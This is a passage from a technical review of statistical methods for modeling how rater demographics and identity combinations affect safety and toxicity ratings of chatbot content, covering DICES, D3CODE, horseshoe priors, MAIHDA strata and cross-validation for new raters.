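Each rater answered between 16 and 25 questions about a conversation, on matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "unsafe" made the overall rating unsafe. Failing that, a single "unsure" made it unsure, and all other ratings counted as safe. The three outcomes have a natural order, so Homan and colleagues used an ordinal probit model. It assumes that an unobserved score lies behind each rating:

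zᵢₖ = β·xᵢₖ + αᵢ + γₖ + εᵢₖ

Here zᵢₖ is how unsafe conversation k seems to rater i. The fixed effects, β·xᵢₖ, cover race, gender, age, education, phase and the products of race with some of the others. αᵢ is the rater's general leaning, γₖ is the conversation's, and εᵢₖ is noise with a variance of 1. In the published model, the rating is "safe" if zᵢₖ is below 1.11, "unsafe" if it is above 1.36, and "unsure" if it is in between. For a college-educated White man in phase 1, β·xᵢₖ is zero when averaged over age groups. If his leaning and the conversation are both typical, he would say "unsafe" about 9% of the time.

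This is a multilevel model, with raters and conversations as its levels, but it is not MAIHDA, because strata are not a level. It has no random effect for South Asian women as a group, so their expected score is the sum of the relevant coefficients. The analyst sets the width of each coefficient's prior in advance, whereas MAIHDA estimates the spread of the stratum effects from the data.

The model needs the rater term αᵢ because, without it, the standard errors of demographic effects can be far too small. Maurer and colleagues demonstrate this with POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments that 262 people rated for offensiveness. In a model with random effects for comments only, the coefficient for Black raters was 0.18 with a standard error of 0.04, a highly significant effect. When they added a random effect for each rater, the coefficient was 0.19 and its standard error was 0.16. Every demographic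 effect that was significant in the first model lost its significance in the second. The first model had treated some 50 ratings from each person as independent evidence about that person's group.

### How much the interactions improved the fit

Homan and colleagues compared models by their expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD). The estimate is the sum of the log probabilities that a model would give to each rating if that rating were missing from the data. Values closer to zero are better. They also calculated marginal R², the share of variance that the fixed effects explain, and conditional R², which also includes the random effects for raters and conversations.

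| Model | ELPD | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | | | |
| Null | −56,412 | 0 | 0.588 |
| Main effects | −47,374 | 0.281 | 0.604 |
| Interactions | −47,349 | 0.297 | 0.604 |
| Conversations with an expert harm rating | | | |
| Main effects | −26,554 | 0.273 | 0.550 |
| Interactions | −26,548 | 0.291 | 0.552 |
| Main effects, sensitivity to harm varies by rater | −26,514 | 0.274 | 0.552 |
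| Interactions, sensitivity to harm varies by rater | −26,510 | 0.266 | 0.556 |

In the full data, adding 49 interaction coefficients (35 for identity and 14 for race by phase) improved the ELPD by 25. Spread over 80,000 to 100,000 ratings, that raises the probability the model gives to a typical rating by about 0.03%. Marginal R², which includes the effects of data-collection phase as well as demographics, rose by 0.016. Conditional R² did not change, because the rater effects had already captured these differences. Homan and colleagues give no standard error for the gain in ELPD, so it is unclear whether even this small improvement is reliable. They write that the interaction models had "roughly the same predictive power as our linear models", meaning those with main effects only, and they value the interactions for the descriptive detail they add.

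The lower half of the table shows that allowing for individual differences between raters improved the model far more than adding interactions with race. An expert had graded some of the conversations from benign to extreme. Letting the effect of this grade vary by rater improved the ELPD by 39. Adding 56 interactions between race and other variables improved it by 6, or by 4 if the model already included these rater-specific effects.

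Interactions can hardly improve ELPD here, because it leaves out one rating at a time and keeps the same person's several hundred other ratings in the data. The model can estimate that person's leaning quite well from those ratings, so their race or gender adds little. Leaving out whole raters would better test how well the interactions predict a new person's judgements.

The null model's ELPD is 9,000 points worse than the other models', but the comparison is probably invalid because the null model may have been fitted to more ratings. Forty-four raters gave no race, and regression software normally drops any rating with a missing predictor. The null model has no race term, so it could keep these raters' ratings. ELPD is a sum over ratings, so a model with fewer ratings to predict automatically gets a total closer to zero. The 44 raters are about 17% of the pool and the ELPD shrank by 16%,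 so missing rows, rather than demographics, could account for the entire gap. The main-effects and interaction models both include race and should have used the same rows, so the gain of 25 between them is a fair comparison.

### What the coefficients show

Some of the 49 coefficients are informative and others are nearly empty. A few examples from the published table, on the scale of the unobserved score:

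| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian × woman | −0.78 | −1.46 to −0.13 |
| South Asian × woman | 0.50 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| Black × woman | −0.24 | −0.95 to 0.45 |
| Black × phase 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 to 1.04 |
| Latine × self-described gender | −0.73 | −2.50 to 1.04 |
| East Asian × nonbinary | −0.01 | −3.20 to 3.22 |

The first row is the strongest argument for fixed-effect interactions in this dataset. Without the interaction, the model's predicted probability that an East Asian woman in phase 1 would call a typical conversation unsafe is 12%, compared with 3% when the interaction is included. The interval for the interaction coefficient is wide (its ends correspond to probabilities of roughly 10% and less than 1%), but it excludes zero, and the estimate is almost the same in the subset with harm ratings. Anyone with a new pool of raters could test this result.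 The coefficient for South Asian women has the opposite sign, is less certain, and partly reflects country, because most of the South Asian raters lived in India.

But only two of the 35 identity interactions have intervals that exclude zero, this one and a curved age trend among the seven raters of "other" race. Even if there were no interactions, about one interval would probably exclude zero by chance. The East Asian result is therefore promising but needs to be replicated, and the subset is not a replication because it contains the same people.

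Six other interactions have intervals that exclude zero, all between race and phase. These do not combine identities, and their meaning is unclear. Raters in phases 1 and 2 judged the same 990 conversations, so the content is unlikely to explain why Black raters were relatively stricter in phase 2. Differences in who took part or how the work was organised seem more plausible.

The empty coefficients have wide intervals. Twelve of the 14 interactions that involve nonbinary or self-described gender have intervals of about ±3. The pool had only one rater in each of those two gender categories and none in these 12 combinations, so their estimates only reflect the prior. (Homan and colleagues describe the prior as a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, which would give intervals of about ±8. The published intervals match a scale of 1.) Three of the interactions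 with phase are also empty, for a total of 15 of 49.

The remaining two gender interactions illustrate a different problem. The coefficients for self-described gender and Latine × self-described gender are both −0.73, evidently because both depend on the same person's ratings. Those ratings can determine only the sum of the two coefficients, about −1.5, which the model divided equally between them. Neither coefficient should be read as a finding about a group.

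In their most dramatic claim, Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters were 3.12 times more likely than White raters to call content unsafe, but only if their education had ended at high school or earlier. The interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. The pool had ten Indigenous raters, and if their education resembled everyone else's, about two of them had stopped at high school. The fuller tables in the earlier version of the paper show that 3.12 is the exponential of a probit coefficient of 1.14, with an interval from −0.23 to 2.75. An exponentiated logistic coefficient is an odds ratio, but an exponentiated probit coefficient is neither an odds ratio nor a ratio of probabilities, so "3.12 times more likely" has no clear meaning. Homan and colleagues put the probability that the effect is positive at 94%, which is a reasonable summary of the model but weak evidence about Indigenous people.

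Named coefficients are also easy to misread. Homan and colleagues conclude that the effects of race "only emerge when race/ethnicity is viewed at its intersection" with other factors. In a model with interactions, however, the coefficient for a race on its own applies only to the baseline categories of the other variables, here men in phase 1. Their model without interactions has clear racial differences, with coefficients on the table's scale of −0.64 for East Asian raters, 0.82 for Indigenous raters and 1.12 for South Asian raters, and all three intervals exclude zero. Golder and co-authors found the same mistake in 63 of 101 analyses published in leading political science journals from 1998 to 2002.

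Fixed-effect interactions helped Homan and colleagues test one hypothesis about rater identity. Most groups of non-White raters had become much stricter in phase 3, which had more unsafe conversations, so the researchers suspected that raters of colour were more sensitive to harm in general. They tested this in the conversations with expert grades, using a separate race-by-harm coefficient for each group. These coefficients showed that the general hypothesis mostly failed. Only the Indigenous coefficient, at 0.23, had an interval that excluded zero (0.03 to 0.43). The estimate for Black raters was −0.01 (−0.14 to 0.11).

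Percentages exaggerate even the Indigenous result. Between benign and extreme conversations, the predicted chance of an unsafe rating rises by 33 points for Indigenous raters, from 20% to 53%, and by 11 points for White raters. The Indigenous rise is three times as large in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as large on the unobserved scale. The two comparisons differ because White raters start from a lower rate, where the same shift on the unobserved scale changes fewer ratings.

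### Penalized interactions

Researchers who distrust their own theories can include a great many interactions and let a prior suppress most of them. Maurer and colleagues did this with the horseshoe prior, which draws each coefficient from its own bell curve:

βⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λⱼ²)

All the coefficients share the factor τ, which the model estimates from the data. If few of them matter, τ is small and shrinks them all toward zero. Each coefficient also has its own factor λⱼ, which can occasionally be very large, so a strong, well-supported effect can avoid this shrinkage. MAIHDA in effect sets every λ to 1, so the horseshoe is a better match when most combinations are unremarkable and a few are extreme.

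The prior makes the distinction between fixed and random effects less clear, because the coefficients share τ. Each coefficient still represents a specific interaction, so an analyst can look up gender × age and see whether any effect remains after shrinkage. Maurer and colleagues count an effect as "surviving" if its 90% interval excludes zero. Without a penalty, a model with 816 coefficients would produce about 80 such intervals by chance.

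Maurer and colleagues modeled ratings from D3CODE, a dataset of online comments that people in many countries rated for toxicity on a five-point scale. After cleaning, the dataset has 139,379 ratings of 4,402 comments by 4,309 raters. The models include the raters' gender, age, country, socio-economic status and moral values, all two-way interactions among these, and interactions with linguistic features of the comments, such as the number of abusive words. To find out which effects would hold for new raters, the researchers randomly divided the raters into two halves of similar make-up and fitted the model to each.

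Roughly half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. "Care", the importance a person attaches to protecting vulnerable people from harm, was the only rater characteristic that did so on its own. Gender, age and country did not. Maurer and colleagues also report four interactions between two rater characteristics. Being from Egypt interacted with age and with socio-economic status, and being from China interacted with socio-economic status and with a belief in equal treatment. None of the four involves gender. About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between a rater characteristic and the words in a comment, and some of these were unstable too. For example, Egyptian raters' response to abusive words survived only in the first half.

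A recurrence rate of one half is worse than it sounds for anyone hoping to reuse a finding, because the two halves used the same comments and instructions and each had about 2,150 raters. The effects that didn't recur may still be real, since a real effect with an even chance of crossing the threshold in each half will cross it in both only a quarter of the time. But a team that had collected only one of these halves could not have told which of its interactions to trust.

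Results from the other datasets also suggest that rater identity affects ratings mostly in combination with other factors. No single rater characteristic survived in POPQUORN or in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 1,385 raters. The latter did yield one interaction between rater characteristics, age and political ideology. Older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. These differences largely cancel out when averaged over ideology, so a model with only main effects would have missed them. Block and colleagues have this kind of pattern in mind, although safety teams do not usually recruit raters by political ideology.

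In a fourth dataset, of social media comments, two rater characteristics survived in all three subsets that Maurer and colleagues tested: whether the rater was happy to see the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both answers are so close to the toxicity rating that they explain little about why raters disagree.

Penalties also have drawbacks. The horseshoe prior shrinks main effects as well as interactions, so part of a real main effect could be attributed to an interaction that remains in the model. The models are also slow, taking 11 to 12 days for each half of D3CODE. And because the prior shrinks uncertain coefficients most, interactions for small groups tend to disappear first, much as they do in MAIHDA. The −0.78 coefficient for East Asian women in DICES is a little over two standard errors from zero and is based on 24 East Asian raters. A horseshoe prior might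 well have removed it if the model had included dozens of other weak interactions.

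## The case that demographic groups say little about individual raters

Strata, fixed-effect interactions and the horseshoe prior are different ways of modeling how groups of raters differ, and some researchers doubt that the choice between them matters much. If two young Black women disagree with each other almost as much as either disagrees with an older White man, even perfect estimates of every group's mean would leave most of the disagreement between raters unexplained.

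### Group averages and individual raters

Suppose five women and five men judge the same 100 chatbot replies. The (invented) numbers show how many replies each person calls unsafe:

| Group | Replies called unsafe by each rater | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 40 |
| Men | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 30 |

The five women call 40 replies unsafe on average and the five men 30, but the two groups overlap heavily. The woman is stricter in 15 of the 25 possible pairs of a woman and a man, or 60%, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. The ten raters' counts have a variance of 475, of which 25 lies between the groups and 450 within them, so gender accounts for about 5% of the variance. Guessing 35 for every rater gives a typical (root mean square) error of 21.8 replies. Guessing 40 for each woman and 30 for each man reduces it only to 21.2.

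The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Concluding that a particular woman must be a strict rater because women are stricter on average would be an example. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White raters, who may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, which doesn't mean that every White rater is.

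### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict individual ratings. They drew a sample from the toxicity dataset with 17,280 raters, consisting of 111,780 ratings that 5,002 people in the United States gave to 22,360 social media comments. They reduced the five-point ratings to "toxic" and "non-toxic" and trained three versions of a neural network.

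In the individual-only version, a language model converts each comment into a list of numbers, and every rater has a separate final layer that turns those numbers into a predicted rating. The group version adds a layer shared by all members of a group, such as raters aged 25 to 34. The shuffled version has the same added layers but assigns raters to groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same. This control shows whether any improvement comes from the groups or just from making the network larger.

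The researchers tested each version on comments that the rater had not judged in the training data. The scores below are macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on toxic and non-toxic comments and has a maximum of 100.

| Raters | Individual only | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Nonbinary | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
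| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

Random groups did as well as real ones. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant, and the same was true for groups defined by education or sexual orientation.

This is a demanding test of whether demographics improve predictions, because the individual layers had already learned each person's habits from about 17 ratings. Once a developer has 17 ratings from the strictest woman in the invented example, knowing her gender adds little. Gender might still help predict the ratings of someone with no track record, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can serve as a starting guess. They also modeled only one characteristic at a time, and suggest that such groups may be too coarse to capture intersectional experiences.

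### Combinations that work as names

Two years later, the same four researchers and two new co-authors addressed both limitations in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025). They combined five datasets, totaling 147,297 ratings by 2,614 raters, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety. The safety ratings came from DICES. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, to predict each person's rating from one of three inputs: the text alone; the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education; or the text and an ID number for the rater. The model received all four characteristics together, so in principle it could learn any interaction between them.

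For raters who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions in every task. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no further difference. For new raters, demographics barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

If the model had learned how women or older people tend to judge, what it learned should have carried over to new women and older people. To find out what it had learned instead, the researchers compared raters whose combination of characteristics was unique with raters who shared one of the most common combinations. Demographics helped mainly with the unique raters. Only one person in the intimacy data was an Asian man aged 25 to 29 with a college degree, so that description identified him as well as an ID number would. The model could memorize his rating habits without learning anything about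 Asian men. Small strata carry the same risk in a regression, because when a stratum has only one rater, its effect is indistinguishable from that person's own leaning.

This is the most relevant evidence against modeling combinations, but it is weak for safety. The test on new safety raters used 86 people for training and 25 for testing, too few to learn what raters in most combinations have in common, and a more capable language model would not solve that problem. The sentiment evidence is stronger, since the model trained on 1,036 raters and demographics still barely helped with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention two reasons for caution. People with rare combinations may have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly, and an earlier study by Fleisig and co-authors found the opposite pattern, in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them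 worse.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes another model that learns from each rater's full combination of characteristics, using datasets with 2,316 and 4,408 raters. The model places raters who label alike close together on a map, where several demographic characteristics form visible patterns. These patterns are hard to interpret because the model receives the demographics as input, and a combination that only one rater has could again act as that rater's ID.

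### What the 92% contains

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the variation in ratings comes from the raters and how much from the content. It uses 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labeled by six people as sexist or not. Its logistic model has random effects for tweets, languages and raters, and fixed effects for the raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

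They attribute 92% of the variance to the tweets. In the body of the paper they assign the other 8% to demographics and residual error, and in the abstract they assign it to demographics alone. Their own estimates give a different breakdown:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Raters | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual (fixed at 3.29) | 3.29 | 7.7% |

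Tweets, raters and language together make up 92.3% of the variance, so the headline figure includes differences between raters. The remaining 8% is the residual variance of a logistic model, which is fixed at 3.29 regardless of the raters' demographics. The demographic variables are fixed effects and are not included in the breakdown.

Some of the demographic coefficients are large. Compared with otherwise similar raters in Europe, raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist. On the log-odds scale that is a difference of 2.9, more than the standard deviation of 2.4 among raters with the same demographics. Raters whose education ended at high school had 0.63 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree, while gender and age made little difference. The model has no interactions, so it assumes that the gap between Black and White raters is the same in Africa as in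 Europe. If that is wrong, the coefficients for ethnicity and region will both be misleading.

The tweets' large share of the variance is not evidence against demographics either, because the dataset includes both plainly sexist and plainly non-sexist tweets. A dataset of borderline tweets would have a much smaller share. Factors that explain the labels may also explain little of the disagreement between raters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) covers physicians who graded AI answers to health questions. The grading criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed about it.

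The 12.9% between raters is the relevant figure for rater identity. It is what remained after the model accounted for the demographic variables. Fitting the same model without those variables would show how much they explained.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some variation within groups comes from people rating inconsistently rather than from stable differences between them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared ratings that the same person gave to two prompts with essentially the same meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. A person's demographics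 are the same for both ratings, so no combination of them could explain the difference.

The researchers then asked whether some kinds of people are more inconsistent than others. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's ratings within the theme / expected variance for a random set of the rater's ratings

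A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied. Lower values suggest a more settled view of the theme. In a model with 14 rater characteristics, including race, gender, age, education and politics, none predicted the ratio at the 5% significance level. Adding the characteristics did not materially reduce the variance between raters, but there was little to reduce. In the final model, the variance was 0.008 between raters, 0.036 between themes and 0.026 for the residual, so differences between raters made up only 11% of the total.

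Inconsistency is a different outcome from a safety rating, because one group could rate every prompt 20 points higher than another and be equally consistent. In this dataset, more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings (the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating is −0.65), but this link is too indirect to show that demographics don't affect strictness. The ratio also rises when a rater distinguishes mild from severe prompts on the same theme, so a high ratio can reflect careful rating. With 97 raters and no interactions in the model, the result provides very little evidence about identity combinations.

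### Demographics and culture in eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues tested more directly how demographics influence safety ratings. They added the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to their basic model of rater and item effects, and measured how far the variance between raters fell. Separately, they added each rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history, defined by researchers using the World Values Survey. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement in fit.

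| Dataset | What people rated | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of AI images | 8.9%* | 2.6%* |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 4.4% | 18.4%* |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 2.7%* | 1.4%* |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 7.4%* | 7.6%* |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 0.8%* | 5.2%* |
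| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | 5.6%* | 0.4% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 1.6%* | 3.3%* |
| Average | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

Demographics improved the fit in six datasets, and cultural zones improved it in a slightly different set of six. Larger reductions in variance were not always statistically significant. The 0.8% reduction in D3CODE, which has about 4,300 raters, was clearly significant, while the 10.5% reduction in NLPositionality, which has about 500, was not. Extra coefficients explain a little variance by chance, so some of the larger percentages are probably too high.

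Culture and demographics also overlap less than one might expect. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zones to a model that already included demographics, the variance between raters fell by another 4.6% on average, and the fit improved significantly in six datasets. They also tested whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity differed between zones. They found clear evidence of this only in D3CODE, where the variance fell by a further 3.0%. D3CODE has the most ratings and is the only dataset that balanced age and gender within each zone, so the others may have had too few people in each combination of zone and demographic group.

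These results support the sceptics' claim about individuals, because about 95% of the variation in raters' general leanings remains after accounting for demographics. Values may explain some of the rest, as the recurring effect of "care" in Maurer and colleagues' D3CODE analysis suggests. But 5% is not unusually low for demographics. All 384 strata together accounted for 5.0% of the variance in Americans' BMI, and researchers still consider those group differences important.

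### Small shares and different labels

Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men call a reply unsafe. Gender accounts for only 1% of the variance in these ratings (0.05² / 0.25), so it is almost useless for predicting what one person will say. Yet with large pools of raters, a majority vote would label the reply unsafe among women and safe among men. Even for the lynching reply in DICES, where the gap between Black and White raters was much wider, race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in their ratings. It is as mistaken to infer from weak individual prediction that groups would reach the same verdict as it is to commit the ecological fallacy.

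The variance between raters also misses differences that arise only with certain content. It measures how much raters differ in general strictness. If a group is 40 percentage points more likely to flag five replies in a hundred and no different on the rest, it is only two points stricter overall. Orlikowski and colleagues noted in 2023 that LGBTQ raters, for example, tend to find homophobic content more toxic than others do, and that their own broad toxicity data were poorly suited to detecting such effects. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined polarization over individual items instead of general strictness. It found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarization in toxicity and hate-speech data, even when some groups had few raters.

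Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often cultural differences could change a label. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would call it unsafe. They flagged the item as culturally sensitive if most people in one quadrant would probably call it unsafe while most people in the others would not. One flagged comment attacked the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

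The method flagged between 10.9% and 13.9% of items in the four datasets with the most usable items, and 3.0% in Severity. Some of these flags must be due to chance. If every rater in two quadrants of 26 had a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe, the method would still flag it about 30% of the time. Raters are less evenly split on most items, so the overall rate of false flags should be lower. Shuffling raters between quadrants, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with their groups, would show how much lower. With a stricter threshold, Saakyan and colleagues flagged about 3% of items, which is still roughly 30 conversations in a dataset the size of DICES-990.

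Most of these studies did not test combinations of identities. The 2023 group layers, the sexism model and the inconsistency model left out interactions between demographic characteristics, and Saakyan and colleagues included only interactions with culture. The 2025 language model could have learned such interactions, but its data included few raters for most combinations.

Main effects explain 5% of the variance in raters' leanings, and health and education research suggests that interactions would add only modestly to that. In those fields, main effects usually account for 60% to 95% of the variance between strata. If the same were true of raters, strata would explain between 5.5% and 8.8% of the variance in their leanings, and interactions would contribute at most 3.5 percentage points of that. However, the 60% to 95% range comes from outcomes such as body weight and test scores, and ratings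 of chatbot replies may not follow the same pattern.

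## Does a stratum model explain rater variance better?

No one appears to have published a MAIHDA analysis of safety or toxicity ratings as of December 2026, so there is no direct answer yet. In the closest studies, Homan and colleagues chose a few interactions and Maurer and colleagues penalized a great many, but neither team compared its interactions with a stratum model. Simulations outside AI favor strata. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) cites work in which some methods matched MAIHDA's accuracy under particular conditions, but none exceeded it under any condition. But standard MAIHDA has one outcome per person. It needs extra terms for raters with hundreds of ratings, and those terms largely determine where a stratum model could do better than the alternatives.

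### A model for many ratings per rater

Education researchers have extended MAIHDA to repeated outcomes. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), a study of introductory physics, nests tests within students, and students within both courses and strata. Ratings are more complicated because each one belongs to both a rater and an item, and many raters judge the same item.

For rater i, who belongs to stratum j, judging item k, the full model is

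zᵢₖ = β₀ + β·xⱼ + uⱼ + αᵢ + γₖ + wⱼₖ + εᵢₖ

As in the DICES model, zᵢₖ is the unobserved score behind the rating. The terms after β₀ are:

| Term | Meaning | What its variance measures |
|---|---|---|
| β·xⱼ | Main effects of the identity categories | (fixed effects, so no variance to estimate) |
| uⱼ | Stratum residual | How far strata depart from their main effects in general strictness |
| αᵢ | Rater effect | How much strictness differs among people in the same stratum |
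| γₖ | Item effect | How much items differ in how unsafe they seem to everyone |
| wⱼₖ | Stratum-by-item effect | How much strata differ over particular items, beyond general strictness |
| εᵢₖ | Rating noise | Everything else |

The noise includes a rater's personal reaction to a particular item. If the rater judges the item only once, the model can't separate that reaction from a slip.

When ratings are on a numerical scale, the analyst estimates the noise variance from the data. For yes-or-no or ordered ratings, the link function fixes it at 1 for a probit model and π²/3 for a logit model. The same ratings therefore produce larger estimates with a logit link than with a probit link, by a factor of about 3.3 for variances and 1.8 for coefficients. Analysts comparing two studies should compare shares of variance.

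The variances also determine how similar any two ratings should be once the model has accounted for the main effects:

| Two ratings by | Variance they share |
|---|---|
| The same rater, of different items | σ²u + σ²α |
| Two raters in one stratum, of different items | σ²u |
| Two raters in one stratum, of the same item | σ²u + σ²γ + σ²w |
| Two raters in different strata, of the same item | σ²γ |

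The model can estimate σ²w only if some items have two or more raters from the same stratum. Otherwise it can't separate the stratum's reaction to an item from an individual rater's.

The usual VPC is less informative for questions about raters, because its denominator includes the variance between items, which depends on how varied the content is. A better measure is the strata's share of the variance in general strictness, σ²u / (σ²u + σ²α).

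Some designs also need a term for the place or project that raters belong to. Bulut's *Crossed random effects in MAIHDA*, a guide to an R package for the method, shows this with mathematics scores from six countries. Adding country to the model noticeably reduces the share of variance between strata, because the model with only strata had attributed some of the country differences to strata. DICES has the same problem, since nearly all its South Asian raters lived in India. But it has only two countries and three phases, so an analyst should enter these as fixed effects. Saakyan and colleagues did so for variables with fewer than about six levels, because a variance estimated from so few is imprecise.

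### Strata divide up the rater variance

Suppose that raters' general leanings have a variance of 0.50, on a scale where the noise variance is 1. Main effects account for 5% of it, the average across the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, and stratum residuals for another 2%, an invented but plausible figure. Adding these terms changes the accounts as follows:

| Source of general strictness | Raters only | With main effects | With stratum residuals |
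|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Stratum residuals | | | 0.010 |
| Individual raters | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.465 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Adding strata doesn't change the total because the model only reassigns variance from raters to strata. A model with only rater effects already accounts for the strictness of a particular young Black woman. The stratum model attributes part of her strictness to her stratum and the rest to her, but its prediction for her barely changes.

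This is why adding interactions left conditional R² unchanged in the DICES analysis. Stratum residuals would have left it unchanged too.

Two other common measures would make for an unfair contest. Marginal R² counts only fixed effects, so it credits a fixed interaction for whatever it explains and gives a stratum residual nothing, even if both describe the same pattern equally well. The drop in rater variance can mislead in the opposite way, by rewarding a model for fitting noise. With 104 raters, adding 17 meaningless interaction coefficients to a model with six main effects would lower a maximum-likelihood estimate of the rater variance by about 18%. (Restricted maximum likelihood, a common alternative, corrects for this.)

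Putting ratings directly into strata and leaving out the rater effect would be a worse mistake. In a pool with about four raters per stratum, each stratum's average would include those raters' personal leanings. These would add a variance of roughly 0.465 / 4.3 = 0.11, so the model would estimate a stratum variance of about 0.12 when the true figure is 0.01. More ratings per person would not fix this. A similar problem arose in POPQUORN, where the significant demographic effects disappeared once the model had a term for each rater.

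If all raters judged the same items, a simple way to avoid the error is to average each person's ratings and run ordinary MAIHDA on the averages, with one outcome per rater. This works for studying general strictness, but it discards all information about which items divide the strata.

### Known raters and new raters

A stratum model could still help with people who have not rated anything yet. The model has no αᵢ for them, but it can use their stratum, among other information.

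Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, distinguish two ways to score a model. Conditional scores use each person's estimated effect and measure how well the model predicts more responses from the same people, which corresponds to leaving out single responses. Marginal scores average over all the effects a person might have and measure how well the model predicts responses from new people, which corresponds to leaving out whole people. The two can favor different models. Merkle and colleagues recommend marginal scores as the default but note that users of popular Bayesian programs, including Stan, typically get conditional ones, often without realizing there was a choice.

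Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, write the score for new groups as a sum. With raters as the groups, it is

ELPD for new raters = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is all of rater i's ratings, and D₋ᵢ is the data without that rater. The model has to predict yᵢ from the rater's identity categories, the items, and the other raters' data.

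The third phase of DICES is convenient for comparing the tests because all 104 raters judged all 350 conversations. The figures below use the variances from the example above and treat ratings as continuous. They also assume that every coefficient and stratum residual is known exactly, so they are the best one could expect.

| What the test leaves out | ELPD gain from main effects | Further gain from stratum residuals |
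|---|---|---|
| One rating at a time | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| One rater at a time | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Leaving out single ratings is almost useless for comparing the stratum model with main effects, because the same rater's other 349 ratings remain in the data. Leaving out whole raters makes the gain from strata more than a hundred times as large, but still only 1.1, with a standard error of about 1.5. Even a perfect stratum model might not clearly outperform main effects on 104 new raters.

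Adding interactions in the DICES analysis produced an actual gain of 25 points, far larger than we would expect from the first row. Some of that gain may not come from combinations of identities, because the model also included an interaction between race and phase, and 13 people took part in both of the first two phases. A phase term can capture a change in how the same person rated between phases, which a constant rater effect cannot.

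A small gain in ELPD can also correspond to an important difference in estimates. *3 reasons why you can't always use predictive performance to choose among models* (2015), a blog post about models of opinion polls, gives an example in which the true share of people who support something is 40%. A model that estimates 41% has an average loss of 0.6732 per person, and one that estimates 44% has a loss of 0.6763. The difference of 0.003 would be hard to detect, yet three percentage points can matter a great deal in an election. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the same point about models that improve estimates for whole states. The blog post's author suggests comparing predictions for states instead of individual voters. The equivalent for ratings is to hold out some raters from each stratum and check how closely each model predicts the share of them who call an item unsafe.

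### Scoring a rater's answers together

Leaving out whole raters means deciding how to score the hundreds of ratings each one gave. Vehtari (2019), in *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, shows how much this decision can matter, using the weights of 30 young rats measured weekly for five weeks. One model gives all the rats the same growth line, and another gives each rat its own starting weight and growth rate.

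| Test | Lead of the model with individual growth lines | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out single weights | 108.8 | 13.8 |
| Leave out whole rats, score each weight separately | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Leave out whole rats, score each rat's weights together | 80.9 | 18.8 |

Neither model can predict whether a new rat will be heavy or light, so they predict any single weight about equally well. But the model with a separate line for each rat accounts for the fact that a rat that is heavy one week will probably be heavy the next, and only joint scores reflect that advantage. Vehtari says joint scores are often the better choice when whole groups are left out.

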